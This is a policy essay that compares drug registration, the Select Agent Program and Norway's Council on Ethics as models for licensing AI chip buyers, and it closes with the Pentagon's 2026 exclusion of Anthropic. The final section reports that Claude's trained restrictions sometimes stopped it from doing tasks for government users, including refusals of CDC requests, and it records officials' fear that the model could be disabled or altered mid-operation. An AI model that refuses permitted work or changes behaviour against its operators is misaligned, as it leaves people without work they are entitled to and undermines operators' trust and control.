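Two American systems judge people who want to keep something dangerous, which is closer to what a chip regulator would do than judging people who want to do a particular job, as bar examiners and contracting officials do. Anyone who makes or prescribes addictive medicines must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), whose officials weigh several factors to decide whether a registration is in the "public interest". A laboratory that works with anthrax or Ebola virus must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The FBI checks each of the laboratory's workers against a fixed list of disqualifications, and inspectors then concentrate on how the laboratory keeps its material.

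### The DEA's public interest test

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use, while doctors can prescribe those in Schedules II to V. The Act gives the Attorney General the power to register the companies and professionals that handle these drugs, and the DEA registers them on the Attorney General's behalf. The Justice Department counts over 2 million registrants.

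Section 823 of the Act lists the factors that officials must consider. For a distributor, these include its controls against diversion, its compliance with state and local law, its drug convictions and its past experience. For a doctor or pharmacy, officials also consider the recommendation of the state licensing board. Each list ends with a catch-all about public health and safety. The factors named for doctors all concern medicine or drugs, so an official who wanted to count an old conviction for tax fraud would have to rely on the catch-all.

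The burden of proof varies too. A company that wants to manufacture Schedule I or II drugs gets a registration only if the Attorney General finds that this is consistent with the public interest. A distributor of the same drugs gets one unless the Attorney General finds that it is inconsistent with the public interest. If the evidence is evenly balanced, only the distributor gets registered. A chip law could similarly presume against a company that wants 100,000 chips and in favour of a university that wants 50.

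To prevent diversion, officials must also consider limiting bulk production to the number of factories that can supply the country under "adequately competitive conditions". A new manufacturer that has done nothing wrong could therefore lose out to companies that are already registered. A good reason to leave such a factor out of a chip law is that established AI companies would probably welcome it.

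For research on Schedule I drugs, the Act divides the judgement between two departments. The Secretary of Health and Human Services assesses the researcher's competence and the merits of the study, and consults the Attorney General about preventing diversion. If the Secretary finds the researcher qualified, the Attorney General can refuse only on grounds that would justify revoking a registration. For marijuana research, Congress later gave officials 60 days to approve a complete application or ask for more information, then 30 days to decide once they receive that information. They must explain any refusal in writing.

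For most doctors, the public interest test is in practice a records check, and officials weigh the factors only when something looks wrong. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2026), the department's internal auditor, the DEA received more than 2.1 million initial and renewal applications in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, or roughly 1,900 a day. A specialist checks each new applicant's background and must refer any derogatory information to an investigator. If the applicant meets the federal and state requirements, the specialist approves a registration that lasts three years.

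The DEA also inspects registrants unevenly. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the DEA leaves medical practitioners out of its annual plan for scheduled investigations, so it may overlook some who break the rules. The DEA does not adequately verify that new registrants have completed the training the law requires. It agreed with the office's recommendations.

The Attorney General must set production quotas for each class of Schedule I and II drug, and a registered manufacturer may not exceed its own share. DEA (2026) set that year's quotas in an order that took effect on 5 January. Quotas limit the harm from approving the wrong company. A chip regulator could do the same by letting a new company buy 1,000 chips and inspecting it before allowing more.

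Under the U.S. Code (2021), officials must send an order that states their reasons and cites the laws at issue before they refuse, suspend or revoke a registration. The applicant or registrant has at least 30 days to prepare and can propose a plan to correct the problem. But the DEA can suspend a registration immediately if there is "imminent danger to the public health or safety".

These protections take time. DEA sent its order to a Pittsburgh doctor in November 2022 and published its decision, *Samirkumar Shah, M.D.; Decision and Order* (2024), 21 months later. An existing registrant can usually keep working during this time, but a new applicant has to wait. An AI company could go through several generations of models in that period.

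### Gonzales v. Oregon

When registration rules include a catch-all criterion for public health and safety, an official may be tempted to use registration to settle a moral dispute. Attorney General John Ashcroft tried this in 2001, and the Supreme Court stopped him in *Gonzales v. Oregon*.

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, which took effect in 1997, lets doctors prescribe a lethal dose of medicine but not administer it. The Congressional Research Service's *Physician-Assisted Suicide and the Controlled Substances Act* (2006) says the patient must be a mentally competent adult whom doctors expect to die within six months, and must ask in writing before two witnesses. Between 1998 and 2004, 208 people died from doses prescribed under the act. The most reliable drugs are in Schedule II, so doctors needed DEA registrations to prescribe them.

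A federal regulation from 1971 lets doctors prescribe controlled drugs only for a "legitimate medical purpose", and between 1997 and 2001 officials interpreted that phrase in opposite ways. The head of the DEA wrote in 1997 that assisting suicide was not such a purpose. Attorney General Janet Reno overruled the DEA the next year, reasoning that Congress had not meant to displace the states as the main regulators of medicine. Members of Congress then introduced two bills to override Reno, but neither passed the Senate. In November 2001 her successor, John Ashcroft, reversed her decision and warned that doctors who assisted a suicide could lose their registrations, even if state law allowed it.

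Oregon sued, along with a doctor, a pharmacist and several patients. In January 2006 the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion pointed out that Ashcroft had not gone through the five factors for doctors. He had instead declared a whole medical practice illegitimate, which would have made the doctors criminals. The power to do that goes far beyond registration. The Act also leaves medical judgements to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Ashcroft had no medical expertise and had apparently consulted nobody outside the Justice Department.

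Kennedy also relied on the Act's purpose, which was to prevent drug abuse and trafficking. He reasoned that if Congress had wanted to let one official set medical standards for the whole country, it would have said so clearly, because it does not grant such broad powers in vague or minor provisions.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the ordinary meaning of the words supported Ashcroft. Congress had told the Attorney General to consider public health and safety. Scalia thought that deciding which medical purposes are legitimate rests on "a naked value judgment", so the Attorney General's lack of medical training did not matter.

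*Deference to Agency Interpretive Rules* (2006), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, also found the majority's reading of the text strained. It attributed the result to a legitimate worry about how much power the Act gave one official, and suggested that courts should demand a clearer grant of power when an agency uses less formal procedures. Much of the case concerned when judges must defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned the main form of that deference in 2024, so a chip regulator that stretched its powers would have a weaker defence than Ashcroft had.

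### A chip regulator with a "public interest" mandate

Suppose Congress passes a law to prevent chip smuggling and catastrophic misuse of AI, and the law lets an agency refuse any buyer whose registration would be "inconsistent with the public interest". A new head of the agency, who dislikes chatbots that act as romantic partners, then announces that companies offering them can no longer buy chips.

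A company could use *Gonzales* to argue that the law was about smuggling and catastrophe, not romance. It could add that the regulator had banned a whole line of business without weighing the listed factors for each company or consulting anyone who knew about the effects on users. This would be a strong case. But *Gonzales* would be little help if the regulator had refused the company because inspectors found 500 chips missing.

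The company's position would be worse if Congress had written that chips should go only to "ethical" companies. A court could then less easily use the law's purpose to narrow the regulator's power, because the purpose would be to judge companies' ethics. Congress could also name romantic chatbots as a reason for refusal. In *Gonzales*, the Court decided what the Act authorised, and it did not decide that the Constitution forbids Congress to give an official such power. Stating clearly which dangers the law is meant to prevent would therefore protect buyers better than replacing "ethical" with a more carefully chosen adjective.

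Two features of the Oregon case might not apply to chips. States have traditionally regulated medicine, which counted against Ashcroft, but they have no comparably long history of regulating AI developers. The doctors and patients could also have an ordinary court review the Attorney General's reasoning, while export control law largely rules out such review.

### How far chips resemble controlled drugs

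Some critics of Plan A, the proposal for the United States and China to license chip buyers, called it a route to a surveillance state. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that the plan resembles the American system for drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Most people hardly notice the system, and a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, though Alexander admits that doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. He expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because chip factories are fewer than drug factories and belong to bigger companies.

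This is a good answer to the critics' claim that registration must lead to a police state. The comparison also works for the supply chain, since each registered company can sell only to another authorised buyer, and a regulator can check one company's sales records against the next one's purchases. A chip regulator would have far fewer large buyers to oversee than the DEA's 2 million registrants, so it could inspect each one more thoroughly.

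The comparison is weaker after the sale, because patients use drugs up. If a pharmacy receives 10,000 tablets and has prescriptions for 9,400, an inspector should find 600 on the shelf, and a shortfall suggests theft or diversion. A data centre that buys 1,000 chips should still have all 1,000 a year later, but counting them would not reveal whether the owner had rented them to a banned customer in another country, because chips can be rented without leaving the building.

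A data centre uses up chip time. Its 1,000 chips provide 8.76 million chip-hours a year, and an inspector could ask who bought each hour. Cloud companies' billing records would be the closest equivalent to a pharmacy's records, but they would show only who had used the chips. A pharmacist also has a prescription from a doctor, who is answerable for the medical reason behind it. No licensed profession vouches for the purpose of a training run, and no state board assesses the competence of AI developers, so a chip regulator would have to make judgements that the DEA can leave to doctors and state boards.

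Revocation would also have less effect. A doctor who loses a registration can no longer prescribe controlled drugs, but an AI company that loses the right to buy chips can go on training models for years with the ones it already owns. Plan A would address this by eventually equipping chips with software that lets either government stop them from running. Alexander concedes that this technology may not be ready in time and that governments might have to rely on cruder off switches at first.

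The biggest difference between registration for drugs and for chips is who creates the danger. Drug registration mainly keeps medicines away from people who shouldn't have them, and it treats registered users as the safeguard. People who worry about catastrophic AI are often most worried about the registered user, a large company that keeps every chip where it should be and trains a dangerous model on them. Laboratories that work with deadly microbes pose a similar problem, because an approved scientist can cause an outbreak by accident.

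### The Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the US health and agriculture departments run together, began in 2003. It covers a published list of microbes and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops, including the organisms that cause smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. Officials review the list every two years. After one review, APHIS (2024), the agriculture department's animal and plant health agency, removed five pathogens, effective January 2025. Three were *Brucella* bacteria, which had been among the most commonly registered agents. A similar review schedule for chip rules would make it harder for officials to leave outdated thresholds in place.

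According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, an institution applying to register states which agents it wants, who will handle them, what work they will do and in which rooms. Inspectors visit before the institution receives a certificate. At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered institutions, over a third of them academic, and 8,902 approved individuals.

Each individual must pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches electronic records for facts that disqualify a person under a federal statute. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people. Seven were in the United States unlawfully, six had convictions for crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one was disqualified on mental-health grounds. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. That is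 not very surprising, since a person disqualified under a list of this kind has little to dispute unless the record is wrong.

A fixed list protects applicants from an official's prejudices, but it is crude. A microbiologist with a serious fraud conviction from the age of 19 could still be barred at 50, whereas a DEA official could consider how much time had passed. The list can also miss dangerous people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army laboratory scientist with authorised access to anthrax, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A search for convictions would not have stopped him. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial.

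For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, institutions must therefore also judge whether each person is suitable before granting access, and keep watching for problems afterwards. Just over half of the registered institutions handled Tier 1 agents in 2024.

Most of the programme's work concerns the material and what scientists do with it. An institution needs permission to transfer an agent, and officials approved 231 transfers in 2024. It also needs permission for certain experiments, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. Even a change in a project's aims requires an amendment to the registration. Officials approved 960 amendments that year, 551 of which changed the description of existing work.

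### What inspectors found

Officials carried out 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one for every registered institution, though some institutions may have had several. They did not suspend or revoke any registrations. They referred one institution for investigation over its inventory and records, and two institutions were following voluntary plans to correct serious problems. In 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's summary of its inspection reports, officials issued 164 final reports and found two violations that required urgent action. A government shutdown that autumn delayed 19 of the reports.

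Laboratories must report every theft, loss and release immediately. In 2024 they reported no thefts and nine losses. One laboratory recovered the missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping. Laboratories also made 273 reports of releases, which include needle-stick injuries and spills outside a safety cabinet. They gave 945 people medical checks or treatment as a result, and none became ill.

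Registered institutions accounted for only 83 of those 273 reports. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, typically hospital or diagnostic laboratories that discover a listed microbe in a patient's sample. The figures show the value of requiring reports from everyone. A chip regulator that heard only from registered buyers could miss a dangerous model trained on older or smuggled hardware. The laboratory figures do not prove that registration makes laboratories safer, however, because a hospital technician often does not know what a sample contains.

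The programme says that, since it began, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no illnesses among the public. This record is encouraging, but a single escape could end it, and nobody knows how many attacks or accidents would have happened without the rules.

### Factors, lists and custody

The DEA's factors let officials consider a person's whole history with drugs, including how serious an offence was and whether the person has changed. The same flexibility allowed Ashcroft to argue that assisting suicide was against the public interest. An official applying the Select Agent list has much less discretion, because Congress made the moral choices in advance. It decided, for example, that a serious conviction should disqualify a scientist and that a reputation for recklessness should not.

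A list is not enough for AI companies, because hardly any executive at a leading developer would be on it. The Select Agent Program can rely on such a basic check on people because it also has detailed rules for their work. A chip regulator could copy many of those rules by approving each data centre before chips arrive, requiring prompt reports of security failures and inspecting every large site about once a year. Chips are easier to track than microbes, since they have serial numbers and do not multiply. Model weights are more like microbes, because a thief can take a copy and leave the original in place, and even a perfect inventory would not reveal the theft.

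Rules on the work itself would be harder to copy. Biologists know which microbes cause deadly diseases, and they have published guidelines for each level of laboratory containment. AI researchers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a regulator would struggle to list the training runs that need permission. The regulator could require permission for all runs above a certain size, but a developer might start new projects far more often than a laboratory changes its research.

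Delay would also be a serious problem. The Select Agent Program considered 15 applications from new institutions in 2024, including two that dated from 2019. Officials approved one of those two in 2024, and the other applicant withdrew. If an AI company waited five years for permission, the chips it had asked for would probably be obsolete.

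## Norway's Council on Ethics and the exclusion of companies

Norway's Council on Ethics is a public body that judges the conduct of whole companies, in almost any industry, to help the state decide which ones it is willing to own shares in. The inspectors who oversee dangerous microbes have a narrower job, which is mostly to check how laboratories store and use them. Norway invests its oil and gas income through the Government Pension Fund Global, or Oil Fund, the largest state investment fund in the world. At the end of 2025 the fund held shares in about 7,200 companies.

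According to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*, the five members that year were a former chief executive of an industrial company, an oil company's lawyer, a plant ecologist, an economist and a specialist in the law of war. They had nine staff, or one for every 800 companies. Until November 2025 the Council recommended which companies to exclude, and Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, made the decision. Parliament then paused new exclusions, partly because it feared the fund would have to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

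### Products and conduct

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies* (2022) allowed the fund to exclude a company for its products or its conduct. They barred the fund from owning any company that produced tobacco, recreational cannabis or certain weapons, including nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. Norges Bank could also exclude mining and power companies that met any of several coal thresholds, such as earning 30% of their income from coal or mining more than 20 million tonnes of coal a year.

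These product-based grounds are mostly rules, because an analyst can often settle a case from a company's accounts. Nuclear weapons were harder because each one has hundreds of specially made components, and the Council thought it impractical to exclude every manufacturer. In 2017 it hired an expert to advise on which components were "key", according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*.

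The conduct-based grounds were standards. Norges Bank could exclude a company if there was an "unacceptable risk" that it contributed to or was responsible for serious wrongdoing. The guidelines listed human rights violations, abuses in war, certain arms sales, severe environmental damage, unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions and serious financial crime. They ended with a catch-all for other particularly serious violations of "fundamental ethical norms".

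The guidelines did not define "unacceptable". In practice the Council considers how serious a violation is, how closely the company is involved and how likely the violation is to continue. An expert committee advised in 2020 that the threshold should be high, but that a looser connection could be enough if the violation was especially serious and easy to foresee. The Council also considers the company's precautions. Its factory investigations showed that companies with good guidelines did not always follow them, so instead of relying on written policies it asks for evidence such as action plans and whistleblowers' reports. A chip regulator could likewise misjudge an AI company if it accepted the company's safety framework without checking how staff applied it.

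Because the test concerns risk, the Council can act before anyone is harmed. In 2025 it made a recommendation about mining in an Indonesian rainforest where an isolated Indigenous group lives. It reasoned that deforestation would take away the group's means of subsistence, and that contact with outsiders could expose people to common diseases they had no immunity to. A council judging an AI developer would have no science as settled as the well-understood biology behind those predictions.

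### From allegation to decision

The Council finds cases through news monitoring, databases, complaints and its own surveys of risky industries. Under the guidelines in force until November 2025, it had to let a company give its views early on. Before recommending exclusion for misconduct, it also had to send the company a draft to comment on. A company could refuse to answer, but the Council might then consider the risk higher. Before excluding a company, Norges Bank had to consider whether it could achieve more as a shareholder, by talking to managers or voting at company meetings. The Bank then published its decision and the Council published its reasons.

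If the evidence was uncertain, the Bank could place the company under observation, normally for four years. In 2023 it did this to two companies that partnered with a state-owned telecoms company in Myanmar, because the government's surveillance of the network could lead to serious abuses. By December 2025 the two companies had separated their organisation and finances from the state company's and started regular human rights checks. Observation let the Council follow these reforms while the fund still owned the shares.

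Exclusion has no fixed length. The Council reviews excluded companies every year and recommends reinstating any that no longer give grounds for exclusion. The fund excluded Thoresen Thai Agencies in 2018 because its old ships had been broken up on beaches in Pakistan and Bangladesh. The Council later recommended reinstatement because the company had not scrapped any more ships. Norges Bank reinstated 20 companies between 2015 and 2025. An excluded company can learn from the published reasons what it needs to change, which Sandvine could not do when it wanted to leave the US Entity List.

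At the end of 2025 the fund was excluding 115 companies on the Council's recommendation and had nine under observation. Norges Bank had also acted on its own against coal companies, excluding 65 and observing 11, which brought the totals to 180 exclusions and 20 observations. Most inquiries end without action. In 2025 the Council examined 363 companies and recommended excluding 17. The Bank is sometimes more lenient than the Council, and between 2015 and 2025 it chose observation for seven companies that the Council had wanted to exclude.

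The Council probably misses many offenders. More than half of the fund's companies are in Asia, but news-monitoring services concentrate on large Western companies, and the Council considers it too dangerous to commission investigations inside the Gulf states. Companies are therefore more likely to be caught where journalists can work freely, though even one in a heavily reported conflict can escape notice. In 2025 the fund's chief executive conceded that the fund should have classed Bet Shemesh Engines, an Israeli company, as high risk and either told the Council or sold the shares, according to European Pensions' *NBIM divests from 11 Israeli companies*.

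### The Caterpillar case

The exclusion of Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery, led to the pause. At the end of 2024 the fund owned 1.23% of the company, a stake worth 24.4 billion kroner. Israeli forces were using Caterpillar's D9 bulldozers to destroy Palestinian homes, farms and roads. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Caterpillar Inc. from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) describes the inquiry.

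The Council first met Caterpillar on 19 November 2024, by teleconference. Caterpillar said it had never sold these bulldozers directly to the Israeli army. It sold them as civilian machines to the US government, which transferred them to Israel, where others added armour and weapons. Caterpillar confirmed that it knew where the bulldozers were going. Asked how it prevented unlawful use, it replied that equipment was difficult to track after delivery, and pointed to the US government's assessments. Deliveries had stopped by then, so the Council did not pursue the case, explaining that exclusion is "not intended as a sanction for past conduct".

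In spring 2025 the US government allowed deliveries to resume. The Council contacted Caterpillar again in April. At a meeting on 28 May, the company confirmed that it had a new order and would start delivering within months. The Council sent it a draft recommendation on 12 June, received no comments and recommended exclusion on 2 July. Norges Bank announced its decision on 25 August, nine months after the first meeting.

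Much of the evidence came from international bodies. A United Nations office had counted 12,936 demolished Palestinian properties in the West Bank and East Jerusalem since 2009. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice had advised that Israel was breaking international law by demolishing homes as punishment and demolishing buildings that lacked permits, which it rarely granted to Palestinians. The Council could rely on the court's interpretation of the law, but still had to decide whether Caterpillar was closely enough involved in the demolitions.

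Caterpillar's best defence was that a bulldozer is a general-purpose machine. The Council accepts that manufacturers can seldom be held responsible for how ordinary construction equipment is used, because owners may resell it several times and use it for many purposes. It rejected the defence because Caterpillar knew who would receive the bulldozers, and extensive evidence showed what that user did with them. By the same reasoning, a chipmaker would not usually be responsible for what a distant buyer did with its chips, but it might be if it knowingly supplied a police force that used them to persecute a minority. The Council's reasoning could therefore apply to AI chips, which Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation almost certainly does not cover.

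Norges Bank excluded Caterpillar and five Israeli banking companies at the same time. Its *Decisions on exclusion* states that the board had "not independently assessed all aspects" of the Council's recommendations but found them sufficiently substantiated. The board also judged that shareholder pressure would not be appropriate. The Council's five members had therefore done most of the ethical reasoning.

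### Why parliament paused the exclusions

The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the fund's decision to divest from Caterpillar, according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund’s ethical divestments*. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested responding with tariffs and visa revocations. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, replied that Norges Bank had decided independently and that it was "not a political decision", as quoted in Construction Briefing's *Trump administration ‘troubled’ by Norway wealth fund’s divestment from Caterpillar*.

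On 4 November 2025 Stoltenberg's government proposed pausing ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the guidelines. Parliament agreed the same day, by 85 votes to 17, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The governing Labour Party needed votes from centre-right opposition parties because its usual allies on the left opposed the pause.

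Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reported that Stoltenberg feared the Caterpillar decision would become a "template" for selling technology shares worth up to $230 billion. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which provide services to the Israeli government, made up $103 billion of the fund in June 2025, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision* (2025) gave broader official reasons, including Norway's most serious security situation since the Second World War, more complex supply chains and a blurred line between civilian and military technology.

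Critics objected that the pause protected companies because of their size. The leader of the Greens said in The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025) that it meant "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want". Cecilie Hellestveit, the Council's specialist in the law of war, resigned in protest. She said in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the technology shares had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality".

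The Council's past practice gives Hellestveit's claim some support. The Council required a close and continuing connection to a violation, and it had declined to recommend excluding many companies that campaigners had listed. But Stoltenberg's fear also had some basis. A cloud company keeps serving its customers and can cut them off at any time, so it would have a harder time than a bulldozer maker arguing that it loses control after the sale. Nobody can know what the Council would have recommended. Its assessments are supposed to ignore financial and political considerations, so it could not have spared a company because selling the shares would be expensive.

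The interim guidelines of 7 November kept the criteria but changed what happens when a company fails them. The Council now sends Norges Bank a confidential risk assessment, and the Bank follows it up as an ordinary shareholder. The Bank may sell shares for other reasons within its mandate, and it can remove companies from the exclusion list but cannot add them. It had not decided on some of the Council's 2025 recommendations when the rules changed, and these became confidential too. The public therefore can't tell which other companies the Council considers an unacceptable risk.

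### The 2026 review

On 15 October 2026, a committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, proposed that the Council keep judging companies independently but stop recommending what to do about them. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company first and could exclude it if that failed. The fund would still publish the names of excluded companies and the reasons. Stoltenberg had told Fouche of Reuters in May that having to give a public reason "creates some dilemmas".

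*Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. Norges Bank could then accept that a technology company posed an unacceptable risk but keep the shares because selling them would cost too much. This would at least make the trade-off explicit, but it would also partly prove the critics right, since the largest holdings are likely to be the most expensive to give up.

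Another proposal would allow investment in nuclear weapons makers based in states that are allied with Norway and recognised as nuclear powers by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, namely the United States, Britain and France. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that Norway relied on NATO's nuclear deterrent but could not invest in the companies behind it. A manufacturer in one of these countries would become acceptable without changing its products or behaviour. The ban on investing in nuclear weapons makers would then depend partly on where a company is based, as the US chip rules of 2026 do.

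*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that a Green politician called the nuclear proposal "completely crazy", while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that the government would make its own proposal after a public consultation. The interim guidelines remain in force until parliament decides.

### What a state owes a company it refuses

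Norway could manage with fairly light safeguards because exclusion does a company little harm. After the fund sold its 1.23% stake, Caterpillar still had its factories, customers and suppliers. Exclusion by such a prominent investor can damage a company's reputation, but no company has a right to Norway's investment. The guidelines were meant to keep Norway from owning shares in companies involved in serious wrongdoing, and they left those companies free to do business.

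A state that denies a company advanced chips does much more than an investor that sells its shares. It uses the law to stop a willing seller from supplying the company, which may have no good alternative. "Unacceptable risk" is a reasonable basis for selling shares but a weak one for closing down a company's main line of work. The regulator should have to prove specific facts, and the company should be able to appeal to an independent body. The Norwegian guidelines gave companies a chance to comment but no right of appeal.

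A chip regulator would also have to be more consistent than the Council. The Council says it needs room to set priorities, and an investor may reasonably sell shares in one polluter before investigating another. But if a regulator refused chips to one AI developer because of poor security and never inspected its main competitor, it would give that competitor a commercial advantage. The regulator would have to examine comparable buyers at about the same time, and if there were many, it would need far more than nine staff.

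Supporters of strict chip controls could reply that a regulator should need less proof than an investor, because the harm it is trying to prevent is much greater. If a company may be about to train a catastrophic model, waiting for firm evidence could be fatal. This is a strong argument for an emergency power to hold back chips while inspectors investigate, but a weaker one for a permanent refusal, since by then the regulator would have had time to gather evidence and hear the company's answer.

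## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the federal test for "unbiased" AI

Norway's Council on Ethics wanted to exclude Caterpillar because the company kept supplying bulldozers it knew the Israeli army would use to demolish homes. In 2026 the US government excluded the AI company Anthropic for almost the opposite reason, after it limited what a military customer could do with its product. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only AI models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Neither decision restricted chips, but both required officials to judge AI companies by their values or conditions of use, as would a law that reserved chips for ethical companies.

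### The limits Anthropic kept

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had looser terms than commercial customers and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations. Its terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these terms and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

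In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

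Pentagon officials thought the military should decide how to conduct lawful operations, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised a practical worry, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

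### The two supply-chain laws

Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that Hegseth made two formal designations on 3 March, each under a different law. Congress defined the risk differently in each law, but both required him to find in writing that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available.

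| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How they might cause it | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Which court heard the challenge | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
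| Result | Judge set the designation aside on 27 August | Judges upheld the designation on 25 September |

Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation that crossed Anthropic's limits. He complained about the company's statements to the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

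The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies also began dropping Claude within days. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

On 26 March the California court suspended the designation under the 2010 law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The appeals court compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

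### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

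In California, the government argued that the dispute was about a contract term, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term privately. Judge Rita Lin rejected this. The limits had been in place for two years, during which a Pentagon security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a Top Secret clearance. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the negotiations became public. Michael himself had written that the risk grew when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

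Lin also thought officials had not acted as though they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in several sensitive areas.

The memo's main technical claim was wrong. Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

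Anthropic could have corrected the mistake if officials had shown it the memo before acting. Lin therefore found that they had violated its right to due process as well as its freedom of speech. She also ruled that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. But she emphasised that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit case. His argument holds even if Anthropic would never sabotage anything, since a commander needs to know in advance what a system will do. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying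 Claude, but it does not explain why a company that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude to write its advertisements, as Hegseth's announcement required.

### The appeals ruling

A month later, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over the foreign operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

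The California record makes one such refusal look less alarming. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought anyone had acted maliciously.

Much of the appeal depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, without implying a bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

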